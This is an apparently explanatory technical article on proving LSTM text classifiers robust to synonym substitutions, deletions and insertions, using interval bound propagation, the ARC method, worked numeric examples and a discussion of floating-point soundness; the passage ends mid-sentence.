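# Certifying LSTMs and other recurrent networks against word substitutions by bounding their hidden states

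## What does it mean to certify an LSTM against word substitutions?

Certifying a network means computing a proof that it gives the correct answer on every input in a specified set. For a text classifier, that set usually contains every version of a document in which near-synonyms replace some of the original words. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network that processes a text one word at a time and stores what it has computed so far in fixed-size vectors. Most methods for certifying LSTMs against word substitutions date from 2019 to 2021. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) presents one of the most general, ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification), which also covers deleted and inserted words.

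Interest in proofs followed a run of successful attacks. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked an LSTM that had 90% accuracy on test reviews from the IMDb collection of film reviews. One review contained the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and the LSTM labelled it negative with 78% confidence. They then changed five words: "terrible" became "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" became "regarded", and "kids" became "youngsters". The LSTM labelled the new text positive with 59.8% confidence.

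They found the five words with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and mutates the ones that come closest to flipping the label. It needs only the network's output scores. On 1,000 reviews that the LSTM had classified correctly, the search flipped the label of 97%, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Alzantot and colleagues also tried the obvious fix of adding 1,000 attacked reviews to the training data and retraining. The new network classified those added texts almost perfectly but was no more robust to new attacks, because there are too many possible rewordings for a sample to represent the rest.

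### The substitution sets and the perturbation space

How many there are follows from a multiplication. Take a text $x$ of $L$ words, $x_1, \dots, x_L$. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, attach to each position $i$ a substitution set $S(x,i)$, which contains the words that may stand there, the original $x_i$ included. The perturbation space $B(x)$ contains every text that takes one word from each set, so its size is the product of the sizes of the sets:

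$$|B(x)| = |S(x,1)| \cdot |S(x,2)| \cdots |S(x,L)|$$

If one word has nine options and the rest are fixed, there are nine texts to test. Two such words give 81 texts, ten give about 3.5 billion, and thirty-three give about $3 \times 10^{31}$. Jia and colleagues report a median of $10^{31}$ variants per IMDb review and a maximum of $10^{271}$. A computer testing a billion texts a second would need roughly 300 trillion years for the median review.

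The substitution sets originate in the attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Ordinary word vectors put words from similar contexts close together, so "good" and "bad" often end up near each other. Counter-fitting, which Mrkšić and colleagues published in 2016, shifts the vectors so that antonyms lie far apart. The candidates for a word are its eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space, minus any beyond a distance limit. Including the original word, that makes at most nine options, and many words have no neighbour close enough and so cannot change. The counter-fitted vectors are used only to build these lists, and the classifier uses a different set of vectors.

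Some neighbours make nonsense in context, so a language model filters them. In the version of Jia and colleagues, a candidate $w$ stays on the list at position $i$ if

$$\log P(x_{i-6},\dots,x_{i-1},\,w,\,x_{i+1},\dots,x_{i+6}) \;\ge\; \log P(x_{i-6},\dots,x_{i+6}) - 5,$$

that is, if putting $w$ among the six original words on either side does not make the passage too much less probable. They apply this filter at test time only. In training the network faces all the neighbours, so that it does not specialise to the quirks of one language model.

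Jia and colleagues made another change that matters more for proofs. They fixed every set of allowed substitutions in advance from the original text and allowed only one replacement per position, which makes the perturbation space a product of independent choices. The original attack altered words one after another and looked up neighbours and language-model scores again in the altered text, so a change in one place could permit or forbid a change elsewhere, and a single word could drift through several replacements. Jia and colleagues also deleted from IMDb reviews every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary of the counter-fitted vectors, because a network could otherwise score well by relying on words that the attacker isn't allowed to replace.

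The network has to keep listed synonyms distinct and still give the same answer when one replaces another. If the lists are fixed in advance, merging all listed synonyms into one symbol would guarantee robustness, because every variant of a sentence would become the same input. But near-synonymy is not transitive, so each step in a chain of substitutions may be fair while the first and last words have nothing in common. Jia and colleagues worked out the classes that merging would need. One class contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", which a sentiment classifier must be able to tell apart. Of the words outside that class, 79% had no neighbours, so merging would have done nothing for them.

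### Robustness at a text, and three ways to measure it

Zhang and colleagues call a network $F$ robust at a text $x$ with correct label $y$ when

$$F(z) = y \quad \text{for every } z \in B(x).$$

Since $x$ belongs to its own perturbation space, a network that misclassifies $x$ is not robust there, even if it gives every variant the same wrong label. The true robust accuracy is the share of test texts at which the condition holds. When the spaces are quite small, one can find it by running the network on every variant, and it is then called the exhaustive accuracy. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, count 2,951 variants of the short sentence "you 've seen them a million times" under at most three typing errors, each replacing a character with one nearby on the keyboard.

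For larger spaces there are two substitutes, and they err in opposite directions. Attack accuracy is the share of texts still classified correctly after a search for harmful changes. The search may miss one, so this figure can only be too high. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof succeeds. A proof may fail where the network is in fact robust, so this one can only be too low. With clean accuracy, the share of unaltered texts classified correctly, the order is always

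$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{exhaustive} \;\le\; \text{attack} \;\le\; \text{clean}.$$

Zhang and colleagues measured all four for an ordinarily trained LSTM on short sentences from film reviews. They allowed up to two synonym swaps and up to two deletions of stop words such as "the" and "to", which left few enough variants to test them all. Their attack, HotFlip, uses the network's gradients to pick promising changes.

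| Measure | Share of test texts | Distance to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.6% | |
| Attack accuracy | 71.9% | 12.7 points: the attack flipped the label |
| Exhaustive accuracy | 68.9% | 3.0 points: a harmful variant exists and the attack missed it |
| Certified accuracy | 4.6% | 64.3 points: every variant is classified correctly, but the proof fails |

The last gap is much larger than the others. The proof failed for 95.4% of the texts, but the network was robust on about two thirds of those. On full-length reviews, nobody can compute the exhaustive accuracy, so we know only that it lies between the certified accuracy and the attack accuracy. For an ordinarily trained LSTM on 1,000 IMDb reviews, Jia and colleagues found an attack accuracy of 6.9% and a certified accuracy of zero.

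### From one state to a set of states

A proof can fail at a robust text because of the way the proof works, and that depends on how an LSTM computes. At step $t$ the network receives the vector $x_t$ of the current word and two vectors left over from the previous step, the hidden vector $h_{t-1}$ and the cell vector $c_{t-1}$. It first computes three gates, which *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) writes as

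$$f_t = \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W^i x_t + U^i h_{t-1} + b^i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t-1} + b^o)$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ come from training. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes each coordinate into the range from 0 to 1, so a gate acts as a row of dials. The rest of the step, in its standard form, is

$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(W^c x_t + U^c h_{t-1} + b^c)$$
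$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell vector survives. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde c_t$ enters it. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell vector shows in the hidden vector, which the next step and the final classifier use. In the words of *Predicting Domain Generation Algorithms with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2016), the gates let the network's state be "read, written or reset".

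Write $s_t$ for the hidden and cell vectors taken together, the state after word $t$. Everything the earlier words can still do to the outcome passes through $s_t$, at least in a classifier that looks only at the final state. (Some, including the LSTMs that Alzantot and Jia used, average the hidden vectors of all positions, and a proof then has to follow those as well.) So instead of asking which texts are possible, one can ask which states are. Let $R_0$ contain only the starting state, all zeros. Then the reachable states after word $t$ are

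$$R_t = \{\, \mathrm{LSTM}(w, s) : w \in S(x,t),\; s \in R_{t-1} \,\}.$$

The network is robust at $x$ exactly when every state in the last set, $R_L$, leads to the label $y$. Checking these states one by one may save no work over checking every text, since $R_L$ can have as many states as there are texts. We can instead replace each $R_t$ with a larger set $\hat R_t$ that contains it and is simple to describe, such as a box with one lower and one upper bound per coordinate. A computer can pass a box through an LSTM step using only arithmetic on the bounds, however many states the box contains.

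This way of reasoning is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for proving facts about computer programs. The one condition on it is soundness. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, states the condition for any operation $f$ and its set-valued counterpart $f^a$: for every input set $X$ of the chosen shape,

$$\{ f(v) : v \in X \} \subseteq f^a(X).$$

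The computed set must contain every point of the true set, but it may contain other points too. Sound operations remain sound when chained, so applying a sound version of a single LSTM step once per word yields a set $\hat R_L$ that is guaranteed to contain $R_L$. If every point of $\hat R_L$ leads to the label $y$, then so does every real variant, and this can be established without listing the variants.

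The box can contain extra points, which are states that no text produces. Suppose two coordinates of a state are always equal, and each can take any value between 0 and 1. The reachable states form a diagonal line, but the smallest box around them is the whole unit square. That square includes the unreachable corner where one coordinate is 0 and the other is 1. If the classifier would answer wrongly only at that corner, the proof fails even though the network is robust.

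The same thing appears at the output as overlapping scores. In Albarghouthi's example, the correct class scores between 0.3 and 0.4 and its rival between 0.1 and 0.2, so the correct class always wins. If the first range instead ran from 0.15 to 0.4, the two would overlap. Some variant might then push the correct class below its rival, or the low score and the high score might never occur together. The bounds cannot distinguish these cases, so a failed certificate is not evidence that anyone can fool the network.

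*SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), calls a method complete if it fails to certify an input only when a harmful input exists, and incomplete if it can also fail when none exists. The complete methods it surveys apply to feed-forward networks, where the problem is NP-complete, and in practice they do not scale to networks of common size. Incomplete methods avoid that computation but leave some robust inputs uncertified. How many they leave depends on the network as well as on the bounds, which is why much of this literature is about training.

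### What a certificate leaves open

A successful certificate proves something only about the texts in $B(x)$. It does not cover a synonym missing from the lists, a paraphrase, or a typing error. For example, Zhang and colleagues' ordinarily trained network labelled "this is pretty dicey material" negative, but labelled it positive once "is" had become "becomes" and "pretty" and the full stop each appeared twice. A proof against substitutions alone would not have covered the changed text, because two of the three changes are insertions. Each certificate also applies to only one document, so a certified accuracy of 70% on a test set proves nothing about the next review. One can run the same computation on that review, but without the true label it can establish only that the network gives all variants the same answer, which may be wrong. Such proofs also usually treat the network's numbers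 as exact, and Albarghouthi points to work in which rounding in machine arithmetic undermined a verified network.

A listed word can also change the meaning, which is a harder problem. In the attacked reviews that Jia and colleagues print, "worst" becomes "toughest", "a creepy guy" becomes "a terrifying buddy", and "incredible" becomes "unthinkable". The language-model filter catches only some of these changes, because it tests each candidate among the original surrounding words and never tests several replacements together. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) sorts candidates by whether they match the sense of the original word, and finds many that do not. It lists thirty candidates for "On" from counter-fitted vectors, including "Orn", "Days" and the Spanish "Sobre".

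How much this matters depends on whether the substitutes need only preserve sentiment or must also read as natural English. Alzantot and colleagues had 20 volunteers label 100 attacked reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. The other answers reflect both changed meaning and ordinary disagreement among readers, so the lists look tolerable for sentiment. They look worse as English. One review altered by the genetic attack ends "the dullest cinema i ve always observed". In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), raters still recognised it as a bad review but gave it a mean naturalness score of 1.5, while other versions of the same review scored between 3.7 and 4.5.

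Tasks that depend on exact content tolerate less change in wording. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that human judges found that only 7% of its attacked texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed meaning and 30% became nonsense. That attack also deleted words and took its replacements from a language model's predictions instead of synonym lists, so the figures do not apply to counter-fitted neighbours. They do show that a replacement can fit its context and still have a very different meaning from the original word.

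The substitution lists can therefore be too short, so that a certificate doesn't cover some rewordings a reader would accept. They can also be too generous and require the network to give the same answer to texts that deserve different ones, in which case failing the requirement isn't a fault. Albarghouthi, like some others, thinks that specification, deciding which property to prove, is harder than verification.

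## How does a box of possible states pass from one word to the next?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a box for the next state from only a box for the current state and a box for the next word. It works one operation at a time, using a rule for each operation that takes the boxes of its inputs and returns a box containing every output they can produce. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used such rules to train image classifiers, which need them only for affine maps and increasing functions. An LSTM also multiplies varying quantities together, and its inputs are words instead of ranges of pixel brightness. Jia and colleagues supplied rules for both the multiplication and the word inputs.

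### The interval rules

Start with the words. Let $\phi(w)$ be the vector that the network uses for the word $w$. The box for position $t$ has these bounds in each coordinate $j$:

$$\underline{x}_{t,j} = \min_{w \in S(x,t)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad \overline{x}_{t,j} = \max_{w \in S(x,t)} \phi(w)_j$$

The box for an input word is the smallest one that contains the vectors of every word in its substitution set. It also contains vectors that belong to no word, because a corner of the box can combine the first coordinate of one synonym with the second coordinate of another.

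Some of that waste can be avoided, as Jia and colleagues point out. We have to draw the box before the network combines information from several words, but we can first compute any operation on a single word exactly, for each word in the set. Suppose two synonyms have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the next operation adds the two coordinates. Both words give exactly 1. If we draw the box first, we get the whole unit square, and the sum then ranges from 0 to 2.

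An affine map multiplies its input by a fixed matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$. Here it is easiest to describe a box with lower bounds $l$ and upper bounds $u$ by its centre $\mu = (l+u)/2$ and its radius $r = (u-l)/2$. The output box then has the centre and radius

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $W$. The absolute values are there because, in the worst case, every input sits at whichever end pushes the output the same way. For $3p - 2q$, with $p$ and $q$ both between 0 and 1, the centre is 0.5 and the radius 2.5, so the output lies between −2 and 3.

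The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent always increase, so applying them to the two ends of $[l,u]$ gives the new interval, $[\sigma(l), \sigma(u)]$ or $[\tanh(l), \tanh(u)]$.

Products take more care because signs can flip. Albarghouthi multiplies $[-1,1]$ by $[-3,-2]$. Multiplying lower end by lower end and upper by upper gives 3 and −2, which are in the wrong order and don't form an interval at all. The rule of Jia and colleagues computes all four products of ends and keeps the smallest and the largest:

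$$[l,u] \otimes [l',u'] = [\min K, \max K], \qquad K = \{\,ll',\; lu',\; ul',\; uu'\,\}$$

In the example the four products are 3, 2, −3 and −2, so the resulting interval is $[-3,3]$. Checking the four corners is enough because a product is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, and a linear function on an interval takes its extreme values at the ends. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends.

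Each of these rules returns the narrowest possible interval for a single output, provided that the inputs vary independently. Albarghouthi shows what happens when they don't, using a tiny network that computes $x + (-x)$, which is always zero. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the rules return $[-1,1]$, because the addition rule receives only the intervals $[0,1]$ and $[-1,0]$, with no record that both came from the same $x$.

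### One LSTM step on boxes

To run a whole LSTM step on boxes, we replace each operation by its rule. Let $\mu_x, r_x$ be the centre and radius of the word's box, and $\mu_h, r_h$ those of the previous hidden vector's box. For the three gates and the candidate, that is for $k = f, i, o, c$, the affine rule gives

$$a^k = W^k \mu_x + U^k \mu_h + b^k, \qquad \rho^k = |W^k|\,r_x + |U^k|\,r_h$$

Capital letters stand for boxes from here on. The forget gate's box is

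$$F_t = [\,\sigma(a^f - \rho^f),\; \sigma(a^f + \rho^f)\,]$$

and $I_t$ and $O_t$ have the same form. The candidate's box $\tilde C_t$ uses the hyperbolic tangent in place of the sigmoid. The new state's box follows from products and a sum:

$$C_t = F_t \otimes C_{t-1} + I_t \otimes \tilde C_t$$
$$H_t = O_t \otimes \tanh(C_t)$$

Since every rule is sound, the whole step is sound. If the ordinary LSTM runs on any word vector in the word's box and any state in the previous box, its new cell state lies in $C_t$ and its new hidden state lies in $H_t$.

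### Why the box is still sound after the last word

That covers a single step, but a certificate requires the same guarantee after the last step. The box $(H_t, C_t)$ is denoted $\hat R_t$, and, as before, $R_t$ contains the states that real variants of the text can reach after word $t$. We can show by induction that $R_t \subseteq \hat R_t$ for every $t$.

Before the first word, the only state is the zero vector, and $\hat R_0$ contains exactly that. Now suppose that $R_{t-1} \subseteq \hat R_{t-1}$, and take any state $s$ in $R_t$. Some text produced it, so

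$$s = \mathrm{LSTM}(w, s') \quad \text{with } w \in S(x,t) \text{ and } s' \in R_{t-1}.$$

By assumption, $s'$ lies in $\hat R_{t-1}$, and $\phi(w)$ lies in the word's box because we built that box around the whole substitution set. The single step is sound, so $s$ lies in $\hat R_t$. This holds for every $s$ in $R_t$, so $\hat R_t$ contains all of $R_t$, and the same argument applies to each later word in the text.

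The proof doesn't depend on which earlier words led to $s'$, because the LSTM computes the new state from the previous state and the current word alone. Zhang and colleagues call this the recursive structure of the network, and the same argument works for any other recurrent cell that has it.

The word choice at each position must also be independent of the others. Fixing the substitution sets in advance ensures this. If a change at position 3 could permit new synonyms at position 8, the box for position 8 would have to include every word that any earlier change could permit. A limit on the total number of swaps also makes the choices dependent. The plain box is still sound under such a limit because it covers all the permitted texts and many others, but ARC gets narrower bounds by tracking the number of swaps.

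The interval version multiplies the centres by $W$ and the radii by $|W|$, so it needs two matrix products where an ordinary run needs one. The other operations work coordinate by coordinate and take little computation compared with the matrix products, so Gowal and colleagues put the total at about two ordinary forward passes. Zhang and colleagues also count two passes, and they prove that the number of LSTM steps grows only linearly with the length of the text. A 200-word review therefore takes 200 interval steps, whether it has nine variants or $10^{31}$. Using a convolutional network rather than an LSTM, Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 IMDb reviews in 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

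### A two-word example

An LSTM with a single unit can be worked through by hand. Let its forget and output gates be constant, $f = o = \sigma(1) \approx 0.731$, its input gate be $i = \sigma(x)$, and its candidate be $\tilde c = \tanh(x - h)$, where $x$ is a one-number word vector and $h$ is the previous hidden value. The hidden and cell states both start at zero. The first word may be 0.5 or 1.0, and the second may be −1.0 or −0.5, which makes four possible texts.

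After the first word, the input gate lies between $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$ and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.731$. The candidate lies between $\tanh(0.5) \approx 0.462$ and $\tanh(1) \approx 0.762$. The product rule gives

$$C_1 \approx [0.622 \cdot 0.462,\; 0.731 \cdot 0.762] \approx [0.288,\; 0.557]$$

The IBP bounds are exact here because both factors are positive and increase with the word. The word 0.5 therefore gives the lower end and the word 1.0 gives the upper end. The hidden value is $0.731 \cdot \tanh(c_1)$, so $H_1 \approx [0.205, 0.370]$, and the same two words give its ends.

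For the second word, the input gate lies between 0.269 and 0.378. The argument of the candidate, $x - h$, ranges from $-1 - 0.370$ to $-0.5 - 0.205$, so the candidate lies between −0.879 and −0.607. The new cell value is then at least

$$0.731 \cdot 0.288 - 0.378 \cdot 0.879 \approx -0.121$$

and at most

$$0.731 \cdot 0.557 - 0.269 \cdot 0.607 \approx 0.244$$

The table compares these bounds with the four real texts.

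| First word, second word | $c_1$ | $h_1$ | $i_2$ | $\tilde c_2$ | $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −1.0 | 0.288 | 0.205 | 0.269 | −0.835 | −0.014 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 0.288 | 0.205 | 0.378 | −0.607 | −0.019 |
| 1.0, −1.0 | 0.557 | 0.370 | 0.269 | −0.879 | 0.171 |
| 1.0, −0.5 | 0.557 | 0.370 | 0.378 | −0.701 | 0.142 |
| Box | 0.288 to 0.557 | 0.205 to 0.370 | 0.269 to 0.378 | −0.879 to −0.607 | −0.121 to 0.244 |

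The real values of $c_2$ run from −0.019 to 0.171, and the box is nearly twice as wide. Every other column of the table is exact, so all of the extra width comes from combining the columns. The box's lower end combines values that no single text can produce together. It uses −0.879 for the candidate, which requires the first word to be 1.0 and the second to be −1.0. But it also uses 0.288 for $c_1$, which requires the first word to be 0.5, and 0.378 for the input gate, which requires the second word to be −0.5.

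We can isolate each of the two mistakes here by fixing one of the words. If the first word is fixed at 1.0, the state after it is a single known point. The second word then affects both the input gate and the candidate. Changing it from −1.0 to −0.5 raises the gate from 0.269 to 0.378, but also makes the candidate less negative, from −0.879 to −0.701. These effects largely cancel, so the real $c_2$ moves only from 0.171 to 0.142. The box also allows the gate value from one word to combine with the candidate value from the other, so it runs from 0.075 to 0.218, about five times the real width.

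Suppose the second word is fixed at −0.5 and the first varies. The cell value $c_1$ and the hidden value $h_1$ rise together, since one is a function of the other. A higher $c_1$ raises $c_2$, and a higher $h_1$ lowers it by making the candidate more negative. In the real texts, the second effect always offsets part of the first. But the box for the state after word one is a rectangle, so it includes $c_1 = 0.288$ with $h_1 = 0.370$, a pair that neither word produces. As a result, the bounds on $c_2$ run from −0.054 to 0.178, while the real values run from −0.019 to 0.142.

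Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, draw this distinction for recurrent networks in general. IBP can lose precision within a step, when the computed box is larger than the smallest box around the step's true outputs, as with the double use of the second word. It can also lose precision across steps, when carrying forward even the best box for one step does not give the best box for the next, as with the dropped link between $c_1$ and $h_1$. Over a long text, such losses can compound.

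In the example, the loss within the step is the larger one, and more computation can remove it. A verifier can run the interval step separately for each word in the substitution set, treating the word as a single point, and then take the join of the results, the smallest box that contains them all. For the second word this gives −0.054 to 0.182, which eliminates nearly three quarters of the excess width. The box is still sound because every real text uses one of the words. A set of nine words requires nine interval steps at that position instead of one. Handling the words separately also excludes the in-between vectors that belong to no word, which matter slightly here. If the first word is 0.5, a fictitious second word at −0.7 would give $c_2 \approx -0.028$, lower than any real text reaches.

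Nothing of this kind restores the link between $c_1$ and $h_1$, because a box cannot represent it. Representing the link requires a different kind of set, or bounds that are linear functions of the inputs.

### From the last box to a verdict

The final layer turns the last hidden vector into scores, and the affine rule turns the last box into an interval for each score. In the usual test, as Xie and Alanwar state it, the box certifies the label $y$ if all its bounds are finite and the lowest possible score of $y$ exceeds the highest possible score of every other class.

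This test wastes some precision, because it bounds the scores separately although they all depend on the same hidden vector. Suppose the correct class scores $h + 0.1$ and its rival scores $h$. The correct class always wins by 0.1, but if $h$ can vary by more than that, the two intervals overlap and the test fails. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the last linear layer with the comparison. If class $k$ has output weights $v_k$ and bias $\beta_k$, and the last hidden box has centre $\mu$ and radius $r$, then the lead of $y$ over $k$ is at least

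$$(v_y - v_k)^\top \mu \;-\; |v_y - v_k|^\top r \;+\; \beta_y - \beta_k$$

The proof succeeds if this number is positive for every rival $k$. In the small example the weights cancel, and the bound is exactly 0.1.

A two-class model often has a single score whose sign determines the answer. Suppose the two-word LSTM above answers "positive" when $h_2 + \beta > 0$. The box for $h_2$ runs from −0.088 to 0.175, while the actual values run from −0.014 to 0.124. With $\beta = 0.1$, the lowest score in the box is 0.012, so the proof succeeds. With $\beta = 0.05$, the lowest score is −0.038, so the proof fails even though all four texts score at least 0.036. With $\beta = 0$, the proof also fails, but correctly, because the text 0.5, −0.5 scores below zero.

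### Bidirectional networks and averaged states

Many text classifiers use a bidirectional LSTM, in which a second LSTM reads the text from the last word to the first. To bound its states, Zhang and colleagues reverse the text and the definitions of the allowed changes, then run the same procedure again. The classifier receives the two hidden vectors concatenated, so the two boxes are concatenated as well. The combined box is sound, but it loses another relation, that the forward and backward states come from the same choice of words. It therefore also includes pairs of states that come from different choices.

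The IMDb model of Jia and colleagues runs a bidirectional LSTM, averages the hidden vectors of all positions, and passes the average through a small two-layer network to get one score. The step-by-step computation produces a box $H_t$ at every position, so averaging the lower ends and the upper ends of these boxes bounds the average vector. This is sound because the running total of hidden vectors can be treated as part of the state. The new total depends only on the old total, the old state and the current word, so the same induction applies. When the allowed changes can alter the length of the text, getting a box for every position takes extra bookkeeping, which Zhang and colleagues also work out.

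Averaging the hidden states can loosen the bounds, because the text that minimises the hidden value at one position may not minimise it at another. It can also tighten them, because early boxes are often narrower than late ones. In the two-word example, the true range of the average of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is 0.095 to 0.247, and its box runs from 0.058 to 0.272. The box is about 1.4 times as wide as the true range, compared with 1.9 times for $h_2$ alone.

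### Rounding

Everything so far assumes exact real numbers. In the worked example, however, the lower bound for $c_2$ is −0.12142, which the text above rounds to −0.121. The rounded interval no longer contains the whole box, so strictly speaking it is not sound. Outward rounding fixes this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which here gives −0.122 to 0.244. A computer has the same problem at every operation, in the seventh or sixteenth digit. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that ignoring such errors can make a verifier issue false guarantees, and that one can search for these cases systematically.

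Outward rounding requires extra computation. The verifier described in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) uses the most pessimistic rounding for each operation, but only on ordinary processors, not graphics cards, and users can turn this off for speed. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) implements outward rounding on graphics cards, where it rules out the standard matrix libraries, doubles memory use and more than doubles the number of arithmetic operations.

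In practice, rounding error seems to have little effect on text certificates. Xie and Alanwar trained small recurrent models on film reviews and certified them against synonym substitution in 64-bit arithmetic. When they rechecked those certificates with outward rounding, none changed. The recheck still relies on a measured accuracy for the software library that computes the mathematical functions.

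Even a correctly rounded certificate is a proof about the network in real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its own numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that outward-rounded intervals always contain the exact result but can miss the one a deployed network computes, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of additions. In 64-bit arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. The guarantee can therefore fail if the verifier and the deployed network add in different orders. Szász and colleagues built image classifiers that deliberately exploit such differences. One had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit, and none of the verifiers they tested covered that kind of change in precision.

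Networks that nobody has sabotaged are much less exposed. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested certificates based on a bound, computed without rounding, on how fast a network's output can change. On three ordinary image classifiers, the search found false certificates for perturbations of roughly $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$. It found none at the sizes people normally certify until Murray altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors. By the same logic, a word-substitution certificate is at risk mainly when the correct class wins by a margin close to the rounding error. Murray also gives a method that accounts for the deployed network's rounding, but it applies only to feed-forward networks whose activation functions introduce no rounding of their own. This excludes LSTMs, which are recurrent and use the sigmoid and the hyperbolic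 tangent.

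## How does ARC count substitutions and handle deletions and insertions?

The interval pass described so far keeps one box per word and doesn't track how many words have changed, so it certifies against all possible swaps at once, even if an attacker may change only two words. For a 200-word review in which each word has eight substitutes, that means about $10^{191}$ texts instead of 1.3 million. The pass also assumes that every variant is as long as the original, but a single deletion near the start shortens the text and moves every later word up one place. ARC solves both problems by keeping several boxes per word, one for each combination of changes made so far.

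Before ARC, interval methods could use a limit on the number of changes only crudely. Huang and colleagues allowed for $\delta$ changes by multiplying each single change by $\delta$. Suppose $\delta = 2$, the word vectors are single numbers, the text is (1.0, 3.0), and each word may rise by 0.5. Changing both words gives (1.5, 3.5). This is the midpoint of (2.0, 3.0) and (1.0, 4.0), the two single changes doubled, so a triangle around the original and the doubled changes contains every permitted text. But the box around that triangle allows each word to rise by 1.0, twice as much as it could with no limit on the number of changes.

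The method helps only if the first layer combines several words before interval bounds are computed, as a convolution does. An LSTM reads words one at a time, so Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, ignored the limit on the number of substitutions whenever they applied IBP to an LSTM. Some recent work, such as Xie and Alanwar's, sets no limit and lets every position change independently.

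### Counting swaps

Consider substitutions alone, with at most $\delta$ of them. The only thing about the earlier words that restricts the later ones is how many swaps the attacker has already used. So we keep a separate box for each number. Let $\hat R_t^{(m)}$ be a box containing every state the LSTM can reach after $t$ words with exactly $m$ of them swapped, and let $A_t$ be the substitution set of word $t$ without the original word $x_t$. There are two ways to have used $m$ swaps after word $t$. Either word $t$ is the original and the $m$ swaps came earlier, or word $t$ is a substitute and $m-1$ swaps came earlier. Hence

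$$\hat R_t^{(m)} = \widehat{\mathrm{LSTM}}\big(x_t,\, \hat R_{t-1}^{(m)}\big) \;\sqcup\; \widehat{\mathrm{LSTM}}\big(A_t,\, \hat R_{t-1}^{(m-1)}\big)$$

Here $\widehat{\mathrm{LSTM}}$ is the interval LSTM step from the previous section, applied to the box around the given words, and $\sqcup$ is the join. The recursion starts from $\hat R_0^{(0)}$, which contains only the zero state. A box that no text can reach is empty, and the join skips it. After the last word, the join of $\hat R_L^{(0)}, \dots, \hat R_L^{(\delta)}$ contains every final state reachable within the limit.

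In the two-word LSTM from the previous section, the original words are 0.5 and −1.0, and their only substitutes are 1.0 and −0.5. The final cell value is −0.014 with no swap and 0.142 with both words swapped. With one swap, it is 0.171 if the first word changes and −0.019 if the second does, so the one-swap box runs from −0.019 to 0.171. Joining the boxes for zero, one and two swaps gives the same range, which is exactly the true range, while the plain box runs from −0.121 to 0.244. With the bias of 0.05, the joined box is tight enough to prove robustness, and the plain box was not.

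A limit of two swaps excludes nothing in a two-word text, so the whole improvement comes from keeping the boxes separate. The result is exact here because each box contains a single state until the last word. In a longer text, a box can combine states from different texts. If every word has one substitute, the one-swap box after ten words covers ten texts. Even then, the box is never looser than the plain box. Each term of the recursion covers fewer words and starts from a smaller set of states than the plain step does, so by induction every $\hat R_t^{(m)}$ lies inside the plain box for word $t$.

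For each word, ARC computes the zero-swap box in one interval step and every other box in two. With a limit of two swaps there are three boxes, so ARC takes five steps per word, or about 1,000 for a 200-word review.

### A language for describing changes

ARC specifies the allowed changes, which can go beyond swaps, in a small language from Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*. Each transformation $T = (\varphi, f)$ consists of two functions. The match function $\varphi$ takes a run of $p$ consecutive words and returns 1 if the transformation may change them. The replace function $f$ returns the set of word sequences of length $q$ that may replace them. The table gives some examples from the two papers.

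| Transformation | Matches | May write instead | $p$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word by a synonym | "movie" | "film", "movies" | 1 | 1 |
| Delete a stop word | "the" | nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate a mark | "!" | "! !" | 1 | 2 |
| Swap neighbours | "to the" | "the to" | 2 | 2 |
| Shorten a phrase | "one of the most" | "the most" | 4 | 2 |

An insertion is a transformation that keeps the matched word and adds something new, as the duplication does. The symbols can be characters instead of words. For example, one transformation models typing errors by inserting a character's keyboard neighbour to its right.

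A perturbation space is then a list of transformations with limits,

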